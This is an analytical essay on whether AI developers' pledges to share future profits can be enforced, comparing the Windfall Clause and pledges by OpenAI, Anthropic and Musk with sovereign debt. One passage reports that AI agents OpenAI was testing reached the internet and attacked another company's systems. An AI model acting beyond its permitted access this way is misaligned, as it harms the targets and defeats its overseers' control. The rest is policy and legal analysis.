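# Whether AI developers can credibly promise to share future gains: lessons from sovereign debt

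## Why a promise to share future AI profits may not be kept

Some developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems), including the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to share very large future profits with the public or to hold back systems they judge unsafe. Whether anyone should rely on these promises depends partly on the developers' character and partly on their incentives. Economists analyze the incentives in terms of credibility. A promise is credible when others have reason to expect the promisor to keep it, either because breaking it would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it or because breaking it has become impossible.

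A developer promises to share its AI profits before they exist, when giving away a share of them costs almost nothing. Payment falls due years later, when that share may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. By then the developer may also be much harder to compel. Today a court can rule against an AI company, a regulator can fine it and a supplier can stop selling it chips. A company whose profits equalled one percent of world output would be in a far stronger position to resist them.

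### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out what a promise of this kind could look like. Writing at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, they proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away a set share of their profits if those profits ever become extreme. They speak of a windfall once a firm's yearly income before tax reaches about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A threshold in dollars would lose its meaning if AI made the whole economy much larger. Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

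| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share owed on profits within that slice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 to 100 percent | 50 percent |

Payments begin when profits are still well below the windfall level. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to get used to paying while the sums were small, and a firm that has already paid will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract. On 2018 figures, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple, with profits of about 0.06 percent of gross world product, would have owed nothing.

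In their worked example, a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under a tenth of its profits.

The same obligation looks small in the year of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching that level of profit by 2060, and that it would then owe the $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they estimate the expected cost at about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year. A single payment in 2060 would be about 750 times that expected cost.

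Directors of a US company must act in the company's interest, and a gift of half a trillion dollars would be hard to defend on those terms. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing, as they do with stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. On this argument, the promise is lawful because its expected cost is low. But a promise that costs the firm little to make is weak evidence that it will pay when the money is due. O'Keefe and colleagues also call signing a "costly signal" of good intentions, which is hard to reconcile with their own low estimate of the cost.

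Firms that sign gain goodwill among customers, easier hiring, and a lower risk that governments will tax them heavily or seize them, according to the proposal. Those benefits start at once, while the payments come decades later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to be less willing to sign once they can see a windfall coming, because signing then becomes expensive. A developer therefore has to commit early, when signing is the weakest evidence that it will keep its promise.

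### Sovereign debt and the willingness to pay

A government that borrows from foreigners is in a similar position. It gets the money now, and the lender cannot easily force it to repay when the debt falls due. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, contrast this with corporate borrowing. If a corporation refused to repay, its creditors would sue, and a court would make it hand over assets, restructure or, in the extreme case, close down. Creditors have much less recourse against a government, because its future tax income and most of its assets are inside its own borders, and it cannot credibly commit to hand over any of these after a default.

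Through the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, the prevailing doctrine of absolute sovereign immunity meant that creditors could not sue a state in a foreign court without its consent. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 ended this for commercial dealings, and Britain passed a similar law in 1978. US courts treat issuing bonds as commercial, and bond contracts routinely waive any remaining immunity, so creditors can now generally sue governments over bonds.

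*Sovereign Debt*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund by Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022), reports that creditors have had limited success in seizing state property abroad. Central bank reserves generally remain immune from seizure, and some governments have placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which has legal protection against such attempts. Lawsuits can still pay off. Panizza and colleagues describe how the Dart family bought $1.4 billion of defaulted Brazilian debt at large discounts, refused a restructuring that all the other creditors accepted, sued in New York, and did much better than the rest.

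Because courts can do so little, economists separate a government's ability to pay from its willingness to pay. Ability shows up in macroeconomic figures. *Sovereign Debt Architecture, Suspended* (Just Money, 2022) observes that willingness is harder to gauge because it shifts with domestic politics and can fail even in good times. In *Why do governments default, and why don't they default more often?*, Buiter and Rahbari (2013) study countries that default by choice, although they are rich enough to pay. They find that sovereign debt relies almost wholly on self-enforcement, in which each side keeps the agreement because continuing it is worth more than breaking it. Under a windfall promise, a developer owes large sums only in years when it is making enormous profits, so it can always pay, and the only doubt is whether it will want to.

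The comparison is useful because lenders do lend to governments, and on a vast scale. An OECD release, carried in DevelopmentAid's *OECD: record global borrowing masks growing debt market fragility*, puts bond issuance by OECD governments at a record $18 trillion in 2026. Only about 0.4 percent of the world's public debt was in default in 2024. That figure makes governments' promises look somewhat more reliable than they are, because rich countries owe most of the total, and Martinez and colleagues point out that such governments borrow heavily from their own residents, on whom it is politically untenable to default. Poorer governments that borrow abroad are the harder test. They default more often, yet Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, find that they too borrow far more than theories based on sovereign immunity would predict. Economists have argued for four decades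 over whether lenders expect repayment because governments fear losing credit, facing sanctions or damaging their own economies by defaulting.

### When keeping the promise pays

In most of these theories, a borrower repays when defaulting would leave it worse off than repaying. Gelpern and Panizza give a simple version, in which the amount of a country's income that creditors can seize after a default determines how much the country can borrow.

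The reasoning carries over to a developer. Write *W* for its yearly windfall, *s* for the share it has promised to give away, and *P* for the penalty, meaning everything that breaking the promise would cost it over the same year: damages, fines, lost contracts, lost customers, dearer capital. A developer that looks only to its own interest keeps the promise only if

*sW* ≤ *P*

If the windfall (*W*) is $1 trillion a year and the promised share is 10 percent, the developer owes $100 billion a year. If breaking the promise would cost it $150 billion a year (*P*), it pays, because defaulting would leave it $50 billion worse off. If *P* then falls to $50 billion while the contract and the profits stay the same, defaulting leaves the developer $50 billion better off every year, so it stops paying. It gains from defaulting whenever *P* is below $100 billion. The largest share that anyone can count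 on is therefore *P* divided by *W*, which in this example falls from 15 percent to 5 percent.

The numbers are rounded. The OECD's figures imply a world product of about $117 trillion, so profits of $1 trillion would be just under 1 percent of it. The illustrative schedule reaches an overall share of 10 percent only when profits are near 2 percent of world product.

*P* must cover the same period as the payment. A single fine of $150 billion exceeds one annual payment of $100 billion. But if a developer owes that payment every year indefinitely, the obligation is worth about $1 trillion at the 10 percent discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, so the developer would do better to default and pay the fine.

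The promise can also fail even if the enforcers do not weaken. If the penalty *P* stays at $150 billion while the windfall doubles to $2 trillion, the developer owes $200 billion, and defaulting costs it less than paying. A progressive schedule makes this worse. Under the illustrative brackets, a developer whose profits grow fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent of world product, owes almost nine times as much. To deter default, the penalty would have to grow nearly as fast, even as the company becomes more powerful.

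Some penalties do grow with the profits. A government that can tax or nationalise a company threatens all of *W*, and O’Keefe and colleagues record a case in which that fear alone seems to have produced an offer of payment. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb, made profits so large that they became a political liability. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. (The governor declined, because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.)

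Some managers would pay because they had promised to, whatever it cost, and the condition does not account for them. But managers retire and owners replace them, so people planning around a payment several decades away have little reason to rely on such a manager being in charge when it is due.

### How a developer could outgrow enforcement

A developer outgrows enforcement when the penalty that enforcers can impose becomes smaller than its gain from breaking the promise. This might happen if the developer makes itself indispensable to its government, moves or hides its assets, or gains political influence or capabilities that states lack. The evidence for these routes varies considerably.

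SpaceX is a clear precedent, though outside AI, for a company being hard to punish because it is indispensable. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that Dragon was the only US vessel able to take astronauts to the International Space Station and back. The White House considered cutting SpaceX's contracts but concluded that most were too important to lose, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). SpaceX had not broken a promise, so the episode is evidence only about the size of *P*. It suggests that a penalty that seems large can shrink quickly when the enforcer needs the company.

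The nearest case in AI went the other way. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift all safeguards on military use of its model, Claude, citing mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a penalty it usually keeps for firms from adversary countries (Axios, *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). It did so even though the military relied heavily on Claude. Until shortly before, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In mid-March a defence official said that the military would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, but that work on installing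 other models was under way (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

In August, a federal judge struck down one designation of Anthropic while the company kept fighting another under a different statute (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

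So in late 2026 a government could still do real harm to a leading developer, even one it depended on. This case seems to differ from SpaceX's because other companies could supply language models, whereas no other US spacecraft could carry a crew to the station. It is conjecture, but a developer with a windfall might look more like SpaceX, since profits on that scale probably require that customers have no alternative.

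Governments have moved assets out of creditors' reach, as the deposits in Switzerland show, and companies shift their legal home abroad to reduce their taxes. No developer has yet moved assets to escape a windfall promise, because none has owed a windfall payment. The likely methods are to book profits in a subsidiary that never signed, pay them out as dividends before the obligation falls due, or sell the firm's AI assets to an unbound buyer. O’Keefe and colleagues respond that the contract can cover subsidiaries, that paying dividends in disregard of a binding debt is illegal, and that the proceeds of a sale count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of those too. These are decent answers to quiet evasion, but they all assume that a court can still make the company obey, which is in doubt.

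The remaining route, through political influence or superior capabilities, is conjecture for developers, but O'Keefe and colleagues still take it seriously. They write that a firm that owed windfall payments would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might defeat legal challenges or bribe, threaten or manipulate lawmakers, judges and police. Their suggested remedies include giving the recipients an ownership stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter conference version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues concede that the contract probably cannot by itself stop a firm that deliberately flouts it.

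A sovereign debt case suggests how a developer might influence a court without bribery. Panizza and colleagues recount a suit against Costa Rican banks after Costa Rica suspended debt payments in 1981. A US appeals court first sided with the banks in 1984, assuming that the US government approved of Costa Rica's attempt to restructure. The Justice Department then told the court that the government did not approve, and in 1985 the court reversed itself, although the debt contract had not changed. An AI developer with enough friends in the executive branch might similarly get the government to sway a court in its favor if it broke its promise to share profits.

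### Where the comparison with governments fails

A developer's home state taxes it, regulates it and can send police to its offices. Gelpern and Panizza criticize standard models for treating states as "defective versions of corporate debtors" and neglecting their authority to make rules, including the rules under which corporations exist. A developer is far from having that authority. While a state already has its protections when it borrows, a developer starts out fully exposed to courts and regulators, with a high *P*, and the worry is that *P* will decline later. Sovereign debt therefore provides evidence about a position that no developer had clearly reached by December 2026.

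A company's owners keep whatever it fails to pay, which gives them a reason to favour default. Employees who joined because of the promise may leave if the company breaks it, and losing them would hurt the company while their skills are scarce. A developer can write the promise into its charter, but whoever controls the company may be able to amend the charter, much as a government can change the domestic law under which it borrowed.

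Probably the most serious gap in the analogy with sovereign debt is that the public has no loan to withhold if an AI developer breaks its promise. Much of the theory of sovereign debt depends on an injured lender who can retaliate, for example by refusing to lend again. A developer may have received only goodwill, permission to operate, or investment. The public stands to gain from a windfall promise but has lent the developer nothing. Investors can withhold funding, but they profit if the company keeps the money.

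Gelpern and Panizza note that governments tend to default in recessions, when paying is most painful. An AI developer's promise to share windfall profits resembles a bond that pays out only when the borrower is doing well, and in theory a borrower with that kind of debt is most tempted to default in a boom. The historical record of defaults in bad times therefore offers little evidence about whether a developer would break its promise when it is most successful.

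The comparison fits promises about safety even less well, because the developer owes restraint. The profit it gives up by not building or not selling a system takes the place of *sW*, and outsiders can hardly check that figure. A debtor can make up a missed payment later, with interest, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous system. The enforcer may also want the developer to break the promise. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked", but a day later, Curi reports, a senior Pentagon official repeated that it was still a supply chain risk. If a government can punish a developer for keeping a promise, the developer will keep it only if it would lose more by breaking it than the forgone profit and the government's punishment combined.

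## What AI companies have promised to share and who can enforce it

Most of the promises that developers had made by December 2026 concern shares in a company, whereas the Windfall Clause would take a portion of yearly profits. A gift of shares needs no threshold or profit formula, because the shares gain value as the company does. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether the giver has kept the promise by looking at who controls the shares.

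| Promise | What it covers | Trigger | Who holds the asset | Who can change the terms | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on investor returns (2019 to 2025) | All returns above a multiple of the sum invested | Investors reaching the cap | OpenAI, until it paid out | OpenAI and its investors | OpenAI's nonprofit; state attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | About 26 percent of OpenAI | None, as the transfer is complete | The Foundation | The Foundation's board | The Foundation; state attorneys general |
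| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund proposal (April 2026) | A public stake in AI-driven growth, size unspecified | Government action | Nobody yet | OpenAI, at will | Nobody |
| OpenAI's reported offer to the US government | Up to 5 percent of its equity | Acceptance by the government | OpenAI | OpenAI, until the government accepts | Nobody, until there is a contract |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, possibly more later | Stockholder approval | A company that Anthropic wholly owns | Anthropic | Stockholders, on narrow grounds |
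| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 80 percent of their holdings | Each founder's decision to give | The founders | Each founder | Probably nobody |
| Elon Musk's pledge (October 2026) | Some of his SpaceX shares | His decision to give | Musk | Musk | Probably nobody |

### OpenAI's cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Of the promises in the table, the cap came closest to a Windfall Clause, since it cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable.

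OpenAI loosened the cap and then dropped it. In 2023 The Economist reported that the limit would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In a recapitalisation completed in October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. Investors swapped their capped interests for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

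Whether the public gained from this change depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps of all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion and that these people were paid first. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its 26 percent stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. On these assumptions, the stake is better for the nonprofit if total payouts are below about $1.35 trillion, and the cap would have been better above that.

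There is still a reasonable case for the exchange. Under the cap, OpenAI would have had to hand over trillions at the height of its power, on terms it had already loosened once. The Foundation owns its shares now and could sell some long before any windfall. If the cap had only a one in four chance of surviving until it mattered, its expected value to the nonprofit in the $5 trillion case was $1 trillion, less than the value of the stake.

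The Foundation's percentage stake shrinks, though, whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others. And the public gets nothing from the Foundation's shares until the Foundation sells them or collects dividends, and then spends the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that in March the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, resilience to AI risks and community programs. One billion dollars is less than 1 percent of what its stake was worth at the recapitalisation.

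### OpenAI's proposals for public ownership

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would hold long-term investments that could gain value as AI companies and businesses that adopt AI grow, and it could distribute the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI left open how the fund would be financed. The paper is advice to governments about a fund covering many companies, and OpenAI owes nothing under it.

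OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government up to 5 percent of its equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing equity in AI companies with the public, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). A company can normally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it.

If the government accepted, it would own part of a company that it also has to police. This would give it its own reason to insist on dividends. It would also lose money on its shares when it punished the company, but with a 5 percent stake this conflict of interest would be mild. If it fined the company $10 billion, it would collect the $10 billion and lose $500 million on its shares. The conflict would be slightly larger if it ordered the company to withdraw a profitable product, because it would receive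 no payment to offset the loss on its shares.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026, a month before its initial public offering (IPO), that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could choose to add more if the company grew in value (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round, 5 percent would be worth about $48 billion. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) still described the 5 percent as a pledge in mid-November, a few days before the IPO closed.

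The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. A company that puts its own shares into a subsidiary has not yet given anything away, because it controls the subsidiary. Accounting rules treat the shares much as if the company had bought them back from investors. The public gains only when the fund passes shares or money to someone outside. Likewise, Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain that Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once the shares move to a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs accounting at Ohio State University, told them that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

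Anthropic says it chose an LLC for flexibility. The fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and the company mentions workers whose jobs AI disrupts. A conventional charity would find such direct payments harder. But a US private foundation must distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, which would be $2.4 billion on $48 billion. An LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less. State attorneys general also probably can't supervise it as they do charities, and that supervision has been the public's main legal check on OpenAI.

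Anthropic had not said by late October who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, EconoTimes reports. It also had not disclosed the baseline for measuring its growth. It promised more details in the coming months, but it was already clear that the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political donations.

Stockholders could try to enforce the company's promises. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed company sue over that duty if they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) announced an IPO price of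 $83 a share, so a charity could have met that threshold by buying about 24,100 shares.

A plaintiff would then struggle to show that the duty required any particular gift, because the law asks directors to balance several interests, and judges defer to directors who are informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway even in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Unhappy investors could not outvote management either, because a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). People who own no shares cannot sue under this law.

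Announcing the fund before the IPO had one legal advantage. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it helped potential investors "know what they're buying". Someone who bought shares in November, knowing about the pledge, has weak grounds to complain later that the gift took value from them.

### Pledges by founders

Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. The new fund makes up 5 percentage points of that, and earlier pledges make up the rest. These include a promise by the seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Ortutay, or 80 percent of their equity in the company, according to EconoTimes. The two amounts are close while nearly all of a founder's wealth is in Anthropic shares, but they diverge as the founder sells shares and invests the money elsewhere.

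Musk's pledge is vaguer. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that in October he pledged to donate some of his SpaceX shares. SpaceX, which he runs, has owned the AI developer xAI since early 2026.

US courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a charity, mostly when the charity has already acted on it, for instance by starting a building the gift was meant to fund. If someone makes only a general statement that they will give away most of a fortune, no one can sue to enforce it, because no particular charity has lost anything if the money never comes. A founder could quickly fix this by signing a binding agreement with a named charity or moving shares into a fund the founder does not own.

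Outgrowing enforcement is in some respects less of a problem for these pledges than it would be for a company's promise. The founders own the shares personally, and the shares are already worth a great deal. Their friends, employees and critics can ask every year whether they have started giving, without waiting for profits to reach 1 percent of world output. But this is social pressure, and the law adds little to it.

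### What a court could award under a Windfall Clause

A developer that signed a Windfall Clause would at least give someone a contract to sue on, but how much that person could recover is less certain. The difficulties are clear in English law, and other common law systems have broadly similar rules.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. If the profits have arrived and the company refuses to pay, the recipient can sue for a debt set by the contract's formula, and the judge has little to estimate. A company that sees the windfall coming can do better by breaking the contract early, for example by selling its most promising technology to a buyer that never signed it. The recipient has then lost only a chance of future payments.

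Under the remoteness rule, English courts compensate only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as a not unlikely result of a breach. Where a loss depends on a chance, the judge estimates how likely the chance was to succeed and awards a matching fraction of the loss, or nothing if the chance seems merely speculative.

The award could therefore be far too small. A judge who accepted the 1 percent chance in O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example would award about $649 million, the obligation's expected cost. If the company's own researchers meanwhile thought the chance was 50 percent, the company would escape an obligation worth about $32 billion. A more sceptical judge would award nothing. To prove the chance was higher, the recipient would need the company's internal research, which the company has every reason to withhold.

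The low odds of a windfall are supposed to let directors lawfully sign such a contract, but they may also lead a judge to refuse damages. The recipient can reply that both sides must have had a windfall in mind, because they wrote the contract expressly for one. That ought to help with foreseeability, but it does not establish what the lost chance was worth.

The other remedy is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. English judges grant it at their discretion, and usually refuse if damages would be an adequate substitute, which they often assume when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse it for a promise of a pure gift, even one in a formal deed. And they will not order a company to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith, so this remedy would be unavailable if a developer had already licensed its technology to an innocent buyer.

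Careful drafting could repair some of this:

- The recipient can give something real in return, so that the contract is no longer a gift.
- The contract can name specific performance as the main remedy. A judge is free to ignore that, but it might still discourage a breach.
- The developer can promise a special class of its own shares in place of money. Nobody can buy such shares elsewhere, so a judge is more likely to order the company to hand them over.
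- The two sides can agree in advance that a windfall is a realistic possibility, which would stop the developer from arguing the opposite in court.
- They can leave the valuation to a panel of experts, whose findings English courts rarely set aside.

English courts may not enforce the agreed statement about a realistic windfall, because they strike out contract terms that impose a penalty far out of proportion to the injured side's legitimate interest. A term could look like such a penalty if it exposed a company to billions in damages, owed to a recipient that had paid little and might never have received anything. The expert panel is weak because the developer helps to choose it and will want people who doubt that AI will advance quickly. The promise of shares seems the most robust of these solutions. Several developers have preferred to pledge shares, but without signing a contract with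 anyone who could demand them.

Even a perfect contract leaves a gap, because courts award what the defendant should have paid and generally refuse to add punishment. Write *q* for the chance that a court makes the developer pay in full, *c* for its legal costs and *R* for everything else that default would cost it, such as lost customers. If the developer owes *sW*, the penalty is *P* = *q* × *sW* + *c* + *R*, and it keeps the promise only if

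(1 − *q*) × *sW* ≤ *c* + *R*

If a developer owes the $100 billion a year from the earlier example and the recipient has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, the developer gains by refusing to pay unless legal costs and other losses come to at least $40 billion. If the chance is 90 percent, that threshold falls to $10 billion. Drafting that improves the recipient's chance of winning therefore helps a lot, but a court alone can deter default only if it is certain to rule for the recipient and to be obeyed. Lawyers call a profitable breach of this kind an efficient breach.

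Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, objected that it is hard to see who could beat a company with a windfall in court. His worry is about *q* in the formula. Such a company could hire the best law firms and appeal for years, and its AI might be better at legal work than any human lawyer. O'Keefe's answer is to give the recipients, in advance, the ownership stake and access to the firm's AI that he and his co-authors proposed.

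The ownership stake looks more dependable than access to the company's AI, because the recipients would hold the stake before any dispute began. They would have to ask for the AI during the dispute, and a company refusing to pay out hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to give its opponents its best tool for legal work. A rival developer's model might do nearly as well, unless the company earned its windfall because it had no close rivals.

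### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Delaware and California both have a standing claim on OpenAI, and a state government is a more formidable opponent than a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

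Both attorneys general used this position when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from the two offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware then spent months on the details, with the investment bank Moelis advising on whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. The attorneys general had leverage because they could object to a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted to complete, and OpenAI has since completed it.

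California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Most of its 28 paragraphs cover safety and control of the company. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a nonprofit committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

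The memorandum does not fix the Foundation's stake or require it to spend anything. The attorney general agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the recapitalisation was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The provision closest to benefit-sharing says the company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, AI models and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

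The enforcement provisions are stronger than those in the other pledges. OpenAI accepts the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court, much as governments waive their immunity when they issue bonds abroad, and it cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a cut in its own special voting rights, or a move of the headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts. The nonprofit must also pay the reasonable cost of reviewing such changes. But the notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto a change, and an attorney general who disliked one would have about three weeks to find grounds for stopping it in court.

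California also had an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum opens by describing the thousands of jobs that OpenAI provides and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta had won. An official who values a company's jobs has some reason to go easy on it. But the commitment to stay also helps enforcement, because a San Francisco judge can much more easily reach a company with its offices and staff in the city.

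Few parties besides the attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. Sovereign debt is different because a bondholder owns a claim and can sell it to someone more determined to enforce it, which is how the Dart family came to sue Brazil. The public cannot sell its interest in OpenAI's mission, so if the attorneys general lose interest or settle for too little, there may be nobody to take over the case.

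### The agreement's first year

Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, wrote in November 2025 that how OpenAI implemented the deal might matter more than its legal terms, and chose five indicators to watch over the following year. A year after the deal, critics concluded in the *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not the intent behind them.

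Their main complaint is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards. Those nine owe duties to both the nonprofit and the company, so they would be on both sides of any dispute about money between the two.

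The critics also point to contracts between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares. One is a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had a personal interest. Such contracts affect how gains are shared because the Foundation, as a 26 percent owner, receives 26 percent of what is left after OpenAI pays its suppliers. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation would lose about $260 million. The shareholdings do not show that OpenAI overpaid Cerebras, which may have offered the best terms available.

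The memorandum sets out the powers of the Foundation's safety committee at some length, but it doesn't specify a staffing level or budget. The critics write that it requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource the committee, but they seem to read more into the agreement than it contains. An attorney general who wanted to challenge the committee's staffing or resources would have to rely on the directors' general duties, which are harder to enforce than a specific staffing level or budget.

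The states became more active after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked another company's systems. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring. California went further and sued both the Foundation and the company in the San Francisco court.

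In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it about the company's safeguards. He brought the case under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. A state can use such laws against a developer that has signed no agreement, including one whose benefit fund is an LLC. No court had ruled on the allegations against OpenAI when Bonta filed the complaint.

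The suit is good evidence that a state will sue a developer whose jobs it values, but weaker evidence of how large the penalty would be. California's unfair-competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. At the maximum, a hundred violations would cost $250,000 and ten million would cost $25 billion. An injunction could hurt the company more than either penalty, because a judge can bar it from a profitable activity until it complies.

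Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He writes that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew of. If he is right, a company that had agreed to regular meetings and timely information still withheld damaging information from its main enforcer. The recipient of a Windfall Clause would need the company's accounts and research records to prove its case, but could not subpoena them until it had sued.

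The states' position may weaken further after OpenAI's IPO, which the company plans for 2027. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material, and he reserved all his rights. He could in principle return to court if he found it had not. But pension funds and small investors may own much of the company by then, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind a deal at the expense of people who had no part in it.

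## Reputation in theory and the need for future finance

When a court may be unable to make a developer pay, the promise's credibility depends on the other consequences of default. For governments, the consequence that economists have studied longest is the loss of future loans. Fear that nobody will lend to it again could make a government pay even if no court would force it to. Whether a similar fear could influence a developer depends on how much it will need other people's money once it has a windfall.

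### How the fear of exclusion supports lending

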